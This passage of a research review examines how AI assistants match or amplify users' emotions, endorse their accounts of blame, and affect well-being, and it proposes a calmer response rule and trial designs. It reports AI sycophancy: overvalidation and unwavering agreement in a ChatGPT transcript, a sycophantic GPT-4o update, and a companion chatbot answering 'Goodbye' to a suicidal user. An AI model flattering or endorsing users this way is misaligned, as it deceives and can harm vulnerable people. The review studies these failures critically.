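Chi and colleagues separately scored a recent assistant's replies for comfort, endorsement and emotional intensity, which few other researchers have done. In August and September 2026, they gave 2,991 Reddit posts to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and collected three replies to each.

### Nine behaviors in nearly 9,000 replies

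About half the posts came from forums for venting and half from forums for advice. The model answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as the writer's close friend and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then checked each reply for nine behaviors and rated the strength of those present from 1 to 4. Factor analysis of 8,930 replies sorted the behaviors into three groups. The examples below apply them to the employee who lost the promotion.

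| Group | Behavior | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | "It makes sense that you're angry." |
| Soothe | Containment (lowering arousal) | "You don't have to decide anything tonight." |
| Soothe | Esteem support | "You put real care into training Dan." |
| Reframe | Reappraisal | "She may not have known the email would go out first." |
| Reframe | Psychological explanation | "Anger often peaks right after a surprise." |
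| Reframe | Disagreeing about blame | "Announcing it by email wasn't wrong in itself." |
| Endorse | Agreeing about blame | "That was unfair." |
| Endorse | Stating motives or outcomes as fact | "She hid behind that email." |
| Endorse | Amplification | "This is outrageous." |

Each Soothe behavior appeared in 80 to 93% of replies, each Reframe behavior in 68 to 85%, and each Endorse behavior in 19 to 40%. A typical reply therefore comforted the writer and offered another way of seeing the situation, but endorsement was fairly common.

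Both personas soothed more than the default assistant did, but they differed in how they treated the writer's account of events. The table shows the changes, measured in standard deviations.

| Persona | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The friend persona took the writer's side more often than the therapist persona did. It stated motives or outcomes as fact in 13 percentage points more replies and agreed about blame in 7 points more. Amplification appeared in 18.6% of replies overall and did not differ reliably by persona. These average differences are modest, but GPT-5.3, an earlier model, also endorsed more as a friend and less as a therapist.

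Venting drew 0.31 standard deviations more endorsement than asking for advice, or 0.23 after adjusting for differences such as the post's length and negative emotion. The gap between friend and therapist was also wider for venting. An employee who only vents about the promotion is therefore more likely to be told that the manager acted in bad faith than one who asks what to do next.

The 18.6% figure for amplification is hard to interpret. The judges counted a reply as amplifying if it raised the emotional intensity or kept attention on the distressing material, and the lowest of the four strength levels describes a reply that only matches the writer's intensity. So some of the counted replies may have only matched the writer, or dwelt on the problem in a calm tone. The judges probably left out other matching replies because they did not raise the intensity. We still don't know how often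 the model matched a writer's anger.

### What ordinary readers noticed

To find out whether people notice these behaviors, Chi and colleagues showed 94 US adults one post each, with its three replies, without saying that an AI had written the replies. There were 30 posts and 90 replies in total. About three adults rated each reply, using a simplified version of the same scoring system. Two annotators from a university counseling program independently scored 60 of the replies.

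The two trained annotators agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay raters recognized 18 of them, or 60% (95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). The majority recognized 86% of the confirmed instances of soothing and 67% of those of reframing. The lay raters seldom reported endorsement that wasn't there, so they mostly erred by missing it.

Even the trained annotators had difficulty identifying endorsement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was .40 for endorsement and .80 for soothing. Agreement between individual lay raters on endorsement was only .08. The 30 instances were those clear enough for both annotators to recognize, so lay readers may miss more of the subtle ones.

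Lay raters also found the three versions about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. The personas differed too little for these ratings to be strong evidence against Cheng and colleagues' experimental finding that people rate endorsing replies more highly. If stating a motive as fact raised a reply's rating by half a point, doing so in an additional 13% of replies would raise the average by only about 0.07 points. The measured gap between friend and therapist was 0.10, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.27, which is too wide to detect an effect that small.

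The study covers only the first reply to each post, and the raters judged support meant for someone else. Chi and colleagues did not measure effects on users, so the link between endorsement and escalating distress remains a prediction.

### Following a user's emotion from turn to turn

Companion chatbots, designed for friendship or romance, offer some evidence about exchanges longer than one reply. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard et al., 2025) analyzed more than 30,000 screenshots that users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, showing conversations with chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI. A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for each of eight emotions. When a user's score rose by one point, the chatbot's score in its next reply rose by 0.33 for joy, 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger.

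Chu and colleagues also looked at the first turn in which a user's score for an emotion passed 0.5. Chatbots then expressed more of that emotion than they did on average, which the researchers call escalation. Because the comparison was with the chatbot's own average rather than the user's message, a chatbot that answered rage with mild irritation would count as escalating. Overall, the chatbots expressed less anger than the users did, and more joy and optimism. That looks more like a muted reflection of the user's mood than amplification, although the classifier's scores measure its confidence that an emotion was present, which is only loosely related to intensity.

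For seven of the eight emotions, users were more often than chatbots the first to pass a score of 0.5. The chatbots mostly followed, like the therapists in the skin conductance study whose clients reported more anxiety. But the screenshots had a median of only five turns, and people tend to post their strangest conversations. Some of the worst replies were unrelated to mirroring, such as when a chatbot answered "Goodbye" to a user who wrote of planning a suicide attempt that night.

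*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) reports a small trial among Afghan women that compared standard GPT-4 with a chatbot set up as a supportive listener. The supportive listener matched the women's language style more closely (by 0.71 standard deviations), and the women rated its responses as more empathic. Closer matching was also associated with smaller differences in anxiety and depression scores (a correlation of −.35), but this links matching to relief only if the difference is the later score minus the earlier one. The correlation is imprecise because there were only about 40 women in the two groups. The supportive listener also offered more comfort, encouragement and praise, any of which could have helped.

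Other research on language alignment deals less with distress. Chiang, Laban and Gunes (2025), in *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?*, found that a robot running GPT-3.5 gave 21 students replies similar in meaning to those therapists had written to people with similar concerns. The study compared the robot's replies with the therapists' replies, not with what the students said. They also describe an experiment in which a GPT-based chatbot that adapted to users' sentiment seemed more competent, trustworthy and supportive. According to *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), such humanlike cues often have small effects that depend heavily on context.

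Mirroring can also go wrong when the system misclassifies the user's emotion. For *Embodied Empathy*, Ye, Phang and colleagues (2026) built a phone app in which users talked to a therapist avatar powered by Google's Gemini while an avatar of themselves as a child stood in the same virtual room. The app classified the emotion in each message and showed it on the child's face and body. The researchers intended the therapist avatar to respond more calmly to negative emotions, much as a parent's marked expression differs from real distress.

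Sixteen adults without a clinical condition used the app for eight days. Several said that seeing the child's mood change made them want to keep talking. But the avatar sometimes reacted to neutral messages, and one participant described an intense fear pose as "weird and unexpected." Ye and colleagues warn that someone only mildly worried could find it jarring to see their childhood self panic. They suggest a button for telling the app that it has the emotion wrong. Rogers thought it essential to give people this chance to correct a guess. The study had no comparison group without mirroring, so its only evidence that mirroring deepened engagement is participants' comments.

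### Testing longer conversations

An assistant's first reply can influence what a user writes next, so small endorsements might accumulate over an hour. Developers need to know whether an assistant steadies the conversation or follows a user into growing distress. An assistant may also follow a user into a delusion, and *DelusionEval* (2026) attempts to measure the chatbot behaviors linked to this. Experimenters can't ethically drive real people into a crisis to see how an assistant responds, so some use a second language model to play the user.

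Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, give a reason to be careful with such tests. They compared ten sets of counseling conversations, some between people and some partly or wholly written by language models including GPT-4o and GPT-5. In the synthetic conversations, patients' distress often fell to a plausible level by the end, but the counselor's behavior predicted how the patient would feel in the next turn less well than it did in real conversations. Patient and counselor sometimes seemed to follow a shared schedule in which the patient recovers about halfway through.

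To test mirroring, a simulated user has to react to the assistant's replies as a real person would. One that recovers on a set schedule would make almost any assistant look calming, and one written to become steadily more distressed would do the opposite. Gong and colleagues found this responsiveness the hardest part to reproduce. Changing the instructions made the timing of recovery more realistic but left responsiveness low.

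In their data, the classifier labeled 24% of the synthetic counselors' turns as empathy, compared with 13% of those by trained peer supporters in real conversations. The real supporters' turns were more often neutral (62% versus 55%). Models writing both sides of a conversation may therefore acknowledge feelings about twice as often as human supporters do.

### A benchmark that rewards matching

Some evaluations of assistants treat emotional matching as a skill. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a good match as a reply whose tone and wording fit the user's emotional state, and distinguishes this from simple mirroring. In one example, a user is disappointed that her boyfriend canceled a date she had spent a long time planning. The benchmark penalizes a reply that tells her to stay positive and rewards one that compares her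 disappointment to a balloon deflating and adds, "That kind of letdown really stings." This reply's subdued tone makes it close to what this report calls acknowledgement, although it also echoes her disappointment.

The researchers tested nine models from 2025 in English and Chinese. They compared replies in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, in which a higher number means more wins. They separately rated emotion regulation, which is how well a reply helped the user cope or see the situation differently. The table gives the English ratings for five of the models.

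| Model | Emotion matching | Emotion regulation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1090 | 1231 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1045 | 1063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1040 | 567 |
| Kimi K2 | 1004 | 1602 |
| GPT-5 | 653 | 1474 |

In English, GPT-5 was rated lowest of the nine models for matching the user's mood but second highest for helping the user regulate it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated well above GPT-5 for matching but lowest for regulation. So the two abilities can be quite separate. The pattern did not hold in Chinese, where GPT-5 was weak on both.

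GPT-5 tended to validate a feeling briefly and then offer a structured list of options. In one Chinese example, a child was hiding under the covers while their parents argued about divorce. Gemini's reply began by offering a hug and called the child helpless and scared, and the researchers praised it for matching the child's emotional intensity. The reply may well have been comforting, but the benchmark measures how a reply comes across, not whether the recipient becomes calmer.

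### Comparisons with human responders

People who read supportive replies written to someone else usually prefer those from an AI to those from a human. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that put the advantage at 0.55 standard deviations for short empathic replies. Raters have also preferred AI replies to those written by doctors, professional supporters and, in Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025), trained crisis responders. But someone reading a single reply can't see the work of a crisis line conversation, such as assessing risk, noticing that a reframing has failed or agreeing on a next step.

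In most of this research, participants didn't choose whether a reply came from a human or an AI, and didn't know which it was. Labeling a reply as AI-generated tends to lower its ratings. Shi and colleagues instead asked people to recall a significant emotional experience and say whether they would prefer to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. In two experiments, they then randomly assigned participants to one or the other for five minutes of text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in the first and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. The human listeners were other participants, who had the same instructions as the AI to be supportive and empathetic.

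Participants who chose the AI and got it rated their conversations more highly than those who talked to a human. Those who wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a human, but their ratings of empathy and enjoyment were not significantly higher. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic in both AI groups, so the difference probably came from participants' expectations rather than what the AI wrote.

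The conversations also changed what people wanted next. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger for a future emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference held regardless of which partner they had originally wanted. Neither experiment included a trained counselor or a close friend, so the results show only that a current assistant compares well with a willing stranger.

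### What happens over weeks

Longer trials have varied warmth, agreement or the topic of conversation, but not mirroring by itself. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking." At the high end it was warm, joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had human experiences, while at the low end it was cold and formal.

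Relationship-seeking versions left people in a better mood just after a conversation, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on loneliness and social connection, or on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being. The estimate for emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small benefit or harm.

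In the first session, people found relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session that gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder about ending the conversations, a sign of attachment, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Ratings from a single conversation, which developers often use in training, would therefore exaggerate how much people like this style in the long run.

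The trial also assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK politics. After a month, those who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was no worse off, and the politics group had improved a little. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have displaced something more useful. This is uncertain because they did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, and the model was not designed for therapy.

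OpenAI and MIT ran a similar four-week trial with 981 people who used ChatGPT daily by text or voice, discussing personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the preregistered outcomes: loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and problematic use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that people who used the chatbot longer each day were more emotionally dependent on it by the end. Participants decided how long to talk, so growing dependence may have caused the heavy use. Loneliness and socializing both fell over the month, but every participant used a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. In a later analysis of the same trial, Shi and colleagues found that preferences shifted towards AI and away from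 humans only when conversations turned personal.

An assistant's agreement may affect people's other relationships. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 participants for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. By the end of one three-week study, users of a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When offered a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better.

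Studies of people who already use companion chatbots have mixed results. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), based on a survey and chat histories that users donated, found lower well-being among people who used chatbots for companionship, especially those who used them intensively or disclosed more about their emotions, though this may be because unhappy people are more likely to seek a companion. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with an AI, concluded that the same systems intensified users' existing emotional states, with good results for some and bad for others. "Amplifier" here refers to the effect on a user's life, not the intensity of the replies.

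The clearest reports of benefit come from Flourish, a generative AI app that offers support based on psychological research and users' strengths. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomized trial of the app. When asked about their experience with it, 58% of participants volunteered that their overall well-being had improved. The researchers caution that some of the benefit may have come from feeling supported or wanting to please the experimenters, rather than from what the app said. A fairer test of the app's style would give the comparison group an equally attentive assistant that replied differently.

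## How far do the crisis line findings apply to assistants, and what style do they support?

Until someone runs such a comparison, developers choosing an assistant's style have to rely on crisis line research, which offers limited evidence against matching. Assistants also differ from counselors in ways that could make matching safer or riskier.

### Four differences between a crisis line and an assistant

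Most people who tell an assistant about a bad day are not in crisis. The employee who lost the team lead job is furious, but will probably still sleep and go to work. *Situating Vulnerability* argues that people with their usual capacity to manage emotions can cope with small errors of tone, while the same errors do disproportionate harm to people whose capacity is strained. If so, "Ugh, that's infuriating" could be risky with a suicidal texter and harmless with the employee. That weakens the case against matching but not the case against endorsement, because everyday upset often involves a quarrel, and Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement made people less willing to repair one.

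How often people use an assistant supports the opposite conclusion. Some texters contact a crisis line repeatedly, but a user can write to an assistant every evening and again at 3 a.m. *Situating Vulnerability* describes "reassurance escalation," in which each reassurance briefly lowers anxiety but repetition strengthens the demand for more. Matching could work similarly if the user becomes indignant again each time they return to the group email. The paper argues that calm acknowledgement, such as "I understand, and I am here," can do the same harm as a cooler offer of options when both are available without limit. It has no data on this, though Kirk and colleagues found that the mood benefit of a warm style shrank over a month while attachment grew. An assistant with a memory could at least recognize that a user is describing the same email for the fifth time, which a counselor meeting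 the texter for the first time can't do.

An assistant is also a machine, so most users have reason to doubt that it feels anger when it writes "that makes me angry too," whereas a counselor who writes this may be telling the truth. Labeling a reply as AI-generated tends to lower its ratings, although people who chose an AI in experiments by Shi, Fang and colleagues still rated it above a human stranger. The label probably lowers ratings of shared anger more than ratings of acknowledgement, because an accurate description of a feeling is useful whoever wrote it. This is an inference, since those experiments did not compare the two.

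On the other hand, counselors have a reason to stay calm that does not apply to an assistant. A counselor who catches a caller's panic may stop thinking clearly, but a model has no physical stress response. A model's tone can still be connected to its accuracy. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained made more mistakes when users were sad. A flaw in a model's responses also affects far more people than a flaw in one counselor's.

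Finally, crisis conversations usually end within an hour, while conversations with an assistant may have no such limit. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told them not to wrap up a conversation unless the user had signaled the end, and never to quit one about mental health. A user and an assistant can then keep returning to the same anger without interruption, which strengthens the case against matching. The extra time also weakens the case for hurrying towards solutions, because a counselor may have only half an hour to reach a next step, whereas an assistant can leave the reply to the manager until tomorrow.

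Because of these differences, a single reply that mirrors the user's emotion is less worrying from an assistant than from a counselor on a crisis line, but a month of such replies is more worrying.

### A candidate rule

The evidence supports a rule with four parts, though not equally well:

1. Acknowledge the feeling in the user's own terms.
2. Stay close to the user's mood in valence, but lower in arousal.
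3. Withhold agreement about facts, motives and blame that the conversation cannot settle.
4. Once the user has had a chance to correct the description, move towards what they can do.

The third part has the best support, because Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned endorsement and measured its effects. Support for the fourth comes from the film experiment by Nils and Rimé and from observational studies of telephone and text lines. Support for the first comes mostly from texters' ratings of their counselors. The second has the weakest support, because nobody has varied arousal while keeping everything else the same.

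When an assistant responds in the user's own terms, it should reuse the words for feelings and reported events, but not absolutes such as "never." In the posts that Chi and colleagues collected, the same people used more all-or-nothing language when venting than when asking for advice, by 0.66 standard deviations. If the employee writes "She never respects anyone," an assistant that repeats "never" accepts an accusation against the manager.

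The second part needs a ceiling. Suppose emotional intensity runs from 0 to 10 and the assistant always replies at 0.6 times the user's level. If the user climbs from 5 to 9, the reply climbs from 3 to 5.4. The assistant is still calmer than the user, but it is following them upwards, the pattern that went with more anxiety in the skin conductance study. A cap would prevent this:

*intensity of the reply = the smaller of 0.6 × intensity of the message, and 4*

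The reply then stays at 4 once the user passes about 6.7. Both numbers are invented, and only a trial could suggest better ones.

An assistant following the rule might tell the employee, "You're angry and hurt that you trained Dan and then found out from a group email. I can't tell why your manager did it that way. Do you want to talk about how this feels for a bit, or think about what to say to her?"

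### Where the rule needs changing

Grief is often low in arousal, so there may be nothing to calm, and a reply with less emotion than the message will seem distant. There may be nothing to solve either. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that their father died last year and that their friends seem tired of hearing about it. The approved reply describes lasting grief as natural, then suggests a support group, therapy, a journal and a memorial project before offering to listen. Someone whose friends seem tired of listening might prefer a question about their father. With grief, the fourth step can wait, perhaps for several conversations.

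The third part is harder to follow when the user is angry about a real injustice. Suppose the employee's company has deducted a day's pay and admitted in writing that the employee worked that day. Declining to call this wrong would be evasive and could hurt the user. *Situating Vulnerability* warns that withdrawing recognition can harm people whose distress comes partly from not being believed. The assistant can base its agreement on what it knows: "They've admitted you worked that day, so they owe you the money." If it has only the user's account, it can begin with "if." In either case, it has no grounds for adding that the company acted out of spite.

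Calming the user may also be the wrong goal here. Anger can motivate someone to finish a tedious complaint, and an assistant that reliably calmed employees would benefit their employers. A steady tone is still useful for drafting the complaint, but success would mean that the employee took a step they still agreed with a week later.

Panic calls for the largest gap in arousal between the user and the assistant, which should use short sentences and ask one question at a time. The assistant should ask about danger and symptoms before it acknowledges the fear at any length, because the user may be in real danger. A racing heart and shortness of breath can come from a panic attack or a medical emergency, and the assistant can't examine anyone. *Situating Vulnerability* identifies delay as the typical failure in a physical emergency, since a soothing reply can keep someone from getting help. For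 someone who panics often, a plan for the next attack may help more than further reassurance.

The second part of the rule is wrong when the user is joyful. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user announces that they got into law school. The approved reply begins "Yessss congrats!", and OpenAI praises it for matching the user's excitement. The rejected reply congratulates the user and then asks whether they feel ready for so much work. But excitement can also be a warning sign. In another example, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants a flight to Iceland the next day. The approved reply acknowledges the energy, mentions the lack of sleep, and encourages rest and a conversation with someone the user trusts. An assistant should return to the calmer tone when a user shows sleeplessness, grand beliefs and sudden spending.

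A suspected delusion also changes the first part of the rule. The assistant can use the person's words for their fear, but not for its cause. OpenAI gives two versions of a message in which a user says newscasters can read their thoughts. If the user shows no distress, the approved reply accepts that the link seems strong to them, explains that minds can find meaning in coincidences, and asks about times when the newscasters mentioned nothing related. If the user is stressed and asks why the newscasters are targeting them, OpenAI marks that reply down for missing the distress. The preferred reply offers sympathy, declines to explain the supposed targeting, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts.

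Even the first approved reply is risky, because its opening tells the user that they seem to "have noticed" a link, and someone looking for confirmation might stop reading there. Long conversations are even harder to handle. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, reviewed the transcript of a user named Brooks and thought that over 80% of ChatGPT's messages in it deserved flags for overvalidation, unwavering agreement and affirming the user's uniqueness. An assistant can avoid this without diagnosing anyone. According to *Situating Vulnerability*, it only needs to recognize that affirming a persecutory belief would be unsafe.

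### Objections to a calmer assistant

Some users want an assistant to share their feelings rather than calm them down. People enjoy being indignant together, and few would criticize a friend for not calming them. De-escalation is a goal of services that people contact when they are in danger, and it applies less strongly to someone who is only annoyed. This is a good objection to making the second part of the rule compulsory. It is a weaker objection to the third part, because a user can reasonably ask for a livelier tone, but asking for agreement doesn't make a guess about the manager's motives true. A sensible compromise would let users change the tone while the assistant stays careful about facts.

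Calm can also read as cold, especially in text, or as a polite way of telling someone to calm down. *Situating Vulnerability* accepts much of this objection, arguing that a colder system is "differently unsafe" rather than safer, and that repeated disrespect does cumulative harm to people in stigmatized groups. Someone who has often heard that they are overreacting may take an even-toned reply as one more dismissal. Mentioning specific details, such as Dan and the group email, helps by showing that the assistant has taken in what happened. The assistant should also avoid commenting on how strong the feeling is. If users still feel judged, the reply is too calm for them, even if a rater approves of it.

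Norms differ by culture, and the research offers little evidence of how much. Most of the crisis line studies come from North America, Europe and Australia, with a few from Asia. In the benchmark by Lv and colleagues, GPT-5 showed weaker emotion regulation in Chinese. This could reflect different expectations, or the model may just write worse supportive replies in that language. Some people may see a friend who won't take sides as disloyal, so the third part of the rule could work less well for them. Developers could adjust the gap in arousal based on how a user writes and what they ask for, rather than guessing from nationality or language, which would mostly reproduce stereotypes.

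The last objection is that steering people's moods without their consent is paternalistic. OpenAI tells its assistant never to steer a user in pursuit of "an agenda of its own," and a hidden policy of calming people down looks rather like one, even if the developer means well. Matching and endorsement also influence people, so no style avoids the problem. Developers can, however, disclose the default and let adults change it. *Situating Vulnerability* adds that the system should infer only what it needs for the reply, let its assessment of the user expire, and change course when the user disagrees with it.

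The same paper shows how easily protection can go too far. It argues that a user's apparent consent is not evidence of autonomy, because someone who has gradually handed over their judgment may be content. It also recommends gentle, early intervention when a user shows signs of attachment, even if the user notices nothing wrong. Both points may be right in some cases, but a developer who relied on them could dismiss any complaint as a symptom. That would conflict with the paper's own principle of treating users' descriptions of their situation as evidence.

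### What OpenAI has published about emotional tone

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec already came close to the candidate rule. It says the assistant should affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming or escalating ungrounded beliefs. Its examples show similar restraint with users who are upset about everyday problems.

| User's situation | Approved reply | Reply marked as a violation |
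|---|---|---|
| Dreads Monday on Sunday night | Treats the dread as real and suggests something small to look forward to | Gives an over-the-top pep talk |
| Is grounded for coming home 15 minutes late | Grants that it feels harsh without attacking the parents | Mocks the parents and suggests sneaking out |
| Hates a coworker who types slowly | Says that sounds frustrating | Ridicules the coworker |
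| Feels lonely tonight | Offers to talk and asks what would help most | Wishes it could hold the user |
| Has romantic feelings for the assistant | Describes closeness as natural | Declares a special connection |

OpenAI's note on the last violation begins "Mirrors user's emotion," but the reply also disparages the other people in the user's life, so OpenAI is objecting to mirroring combined with exclusivity. In another example, OpenAI rejects "Me too" as an answer to a sad user because the assistant would be pretending to have feelings. That also rules out matching a user's anger by claiming to be furious.

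OpenAI's guidance fits poorly with the crisis line findings on two points. For conversations about mental health, OpenAI told the assistant to help users feel heard and explore their experience instead of focusing on "fixing" the problem. In several studies, problem solving was associated with better outcomes, although those counselors worked on solutions with the help-seeker, which is different from a model giving instructions. OpenAI also suggested general praise such as "It takes a lot of strength to reach out," but one texter whom LaForge and colleagues interviewed found that kind of praise unsatisfying.

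Users could not override the rules on self-harm, delusions and mania. They could change the approach to mental health support by asking explicitly, and a hint in the conversation was enough to change how warm the assistant was. For example, a user could get the assistant to act as a fiercer friend, but could not get it to confirm that newscasters were reading their thoughts. This resembles the compromise in which tone is adjustable but care about facts is fixed.

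OpenAI has since rewritten the document around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attention to people's circumstances and relevant social norms, and agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both fit the rule well. But OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, so the 2025 examples show how it once applied its principles and may not reflect what it now requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, but complained that many new examples have obvious answers and give little help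 with hard cases.

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI also wrote in the changelog that style should depend more on users' preferences. This answers some of the objections about company and culture, but it may also bring back endorsement if users ask for a friend. Chi and colleagues found a gap in endorsement between the friend and therapist personas, which grew to 0.43 standard deviations after they adjusted for reply length. OpenAI had clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). If models apply that guidance to a user's theory about an absent manager, it could counteract the problem.

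*Situating Vulnerability* goes further than OpenAI did in 2025. For distressed users, it recommends regulating emotion instead of mirroring it, acknowledging before advising, and limiting the intensity and length of the exchange. The limit on length conflicts with OpenAI's instructions not to wrap up or quit. Cutting off a distressed person could be cruel, but an endless conversation could keep them distressed. A crisis counselor handles this by agreeing on a next step and then ending the conversation. An assistant could similarly propose a pause and a time to come back to the subject, while still answering if the user writes again.

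Published rules also describe only intended behavior, which models may not follow. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that the sycophantic GPT-4o update broke a rule OpenAI had already published. *Situating Vulnerability* has the same limitation. It presents no new data and concedes that its requirements exceed what current systems reliably do.

### Training and testing without relying on approval

Developers could start by labeling replies separately for acknowledgement, endorsement and intensity. Lay raters would be a poor source for the endorsement label. In the study by Chi and colleagues, the majority judgment of lay raters missed 40% of the clear cases of endorsement and wrongly reported it in 14% of the cases where it was absent. If 300 of 1,000 replies contained endorsement, lay raters with those error rates would flag 180 of them and 98 of the other 700, so more than a third of their flags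 would be wrong.

The two language models used as judges did better, with agreement of .63 and .65 with the average of two trained annotators. Chi and colleagues caution that such judges may share blind spots with the models they score, so trained people would still need to check samples. These reviewers would also need to record whether the conversation supports the endorsement. For example, "They owe you the money" and "she hid behind that email" both take the user's side, but only the second is a guess.

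With those labels, a developer could replace a single approval score with something like this:

*reward = approval + a × acknowledgement − b × unsupported endorsement − c × excess intensity*

Excess intensity is the amount by which a reply's intensity exceeds its target, such as the capped level above. The developer would turn that term off for ordinary good news. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are hard to set. They should come from trials that measure how users fare, because if developers choose them by asking which resulting model people like best, they will again be optimizing for approval.

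Chi and colleagues also suggest an automatic check that finds strong endorsement in a draft and adds a reframing step where appropriate. They propose testing whether this reduces endorsement without making users feel less supported or less in control. Simply deleting the unsupported claim might be safer, because an angry person can take early reframing as a rejection of their feelings.

OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. Its safety report in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes the MentalHealthBench benchmark and tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies. Simulations can expose failures cheaply. But Gong and colleagues found that simulated patients respond less to what a counselor does than real patients do, so simulations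 can't show which style calms people.

Testing whether the crisis line findings apply to assistants would take a randomized trial with real users. Adults who agreed to take part would use one of two versions of an assistant for a month. One would match the user's emotional intensity, and the other would acknowledge the feeling more calmly. Everything else would stay the same, including the facts mentioned, the length and the closing question, and neither version would guess at motives. Judges would check samples to confirm that the versions differed only in intensity. Anyone at risk of suicide would leave the experiment and get the developer's usual crisis response.

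| When | What to ask | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first reply | How upset and how agitated are you, from 0 to 10? | Starting point |
| At the end of the conversation | The same questions, then whether it helped and whether you felt judged | Relief, separately from approval |
| Two days later, after a reminder of the event | How upset does it make you now? | Recovery |
| Four weeks later | What did you do about it, and whom else did you talk to? | Later actions and relationships |

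Asking about mood before the first reply would put some people off, so the assistant could ask in only a few randomly chosen conversations per user. The researchers should also try to reach people who left midway and keep them in the analysis, since a style that drives away the angriest users would otherwise look calming.

Such a trial would be a manageable size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7 / *d*² people. For a difference of 0.2, that is 392. If mood before the conversation correlates with mood afterwards at 0.6, adjusting for it reduces the number to about 251. If only half the participants answer two days later, the trial would need to recruit about 500 per group. The total of 1,000 is about half the size of Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. Detecting harms that affect only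 a few users would require a much larger sample.

A third group could choose between the two styles and switch at any time. This would test the objection about consent by showing whether people who pick matching do worse than people who had no choice. It would also show how many change their minds after a few weeks. Developers would have little reason to withhold matching if people assigned to it liked their assistant better and were just as calm two days later. If those people liked it better but were still angrier, developers would know not to rely on approval when choosing between the styles.
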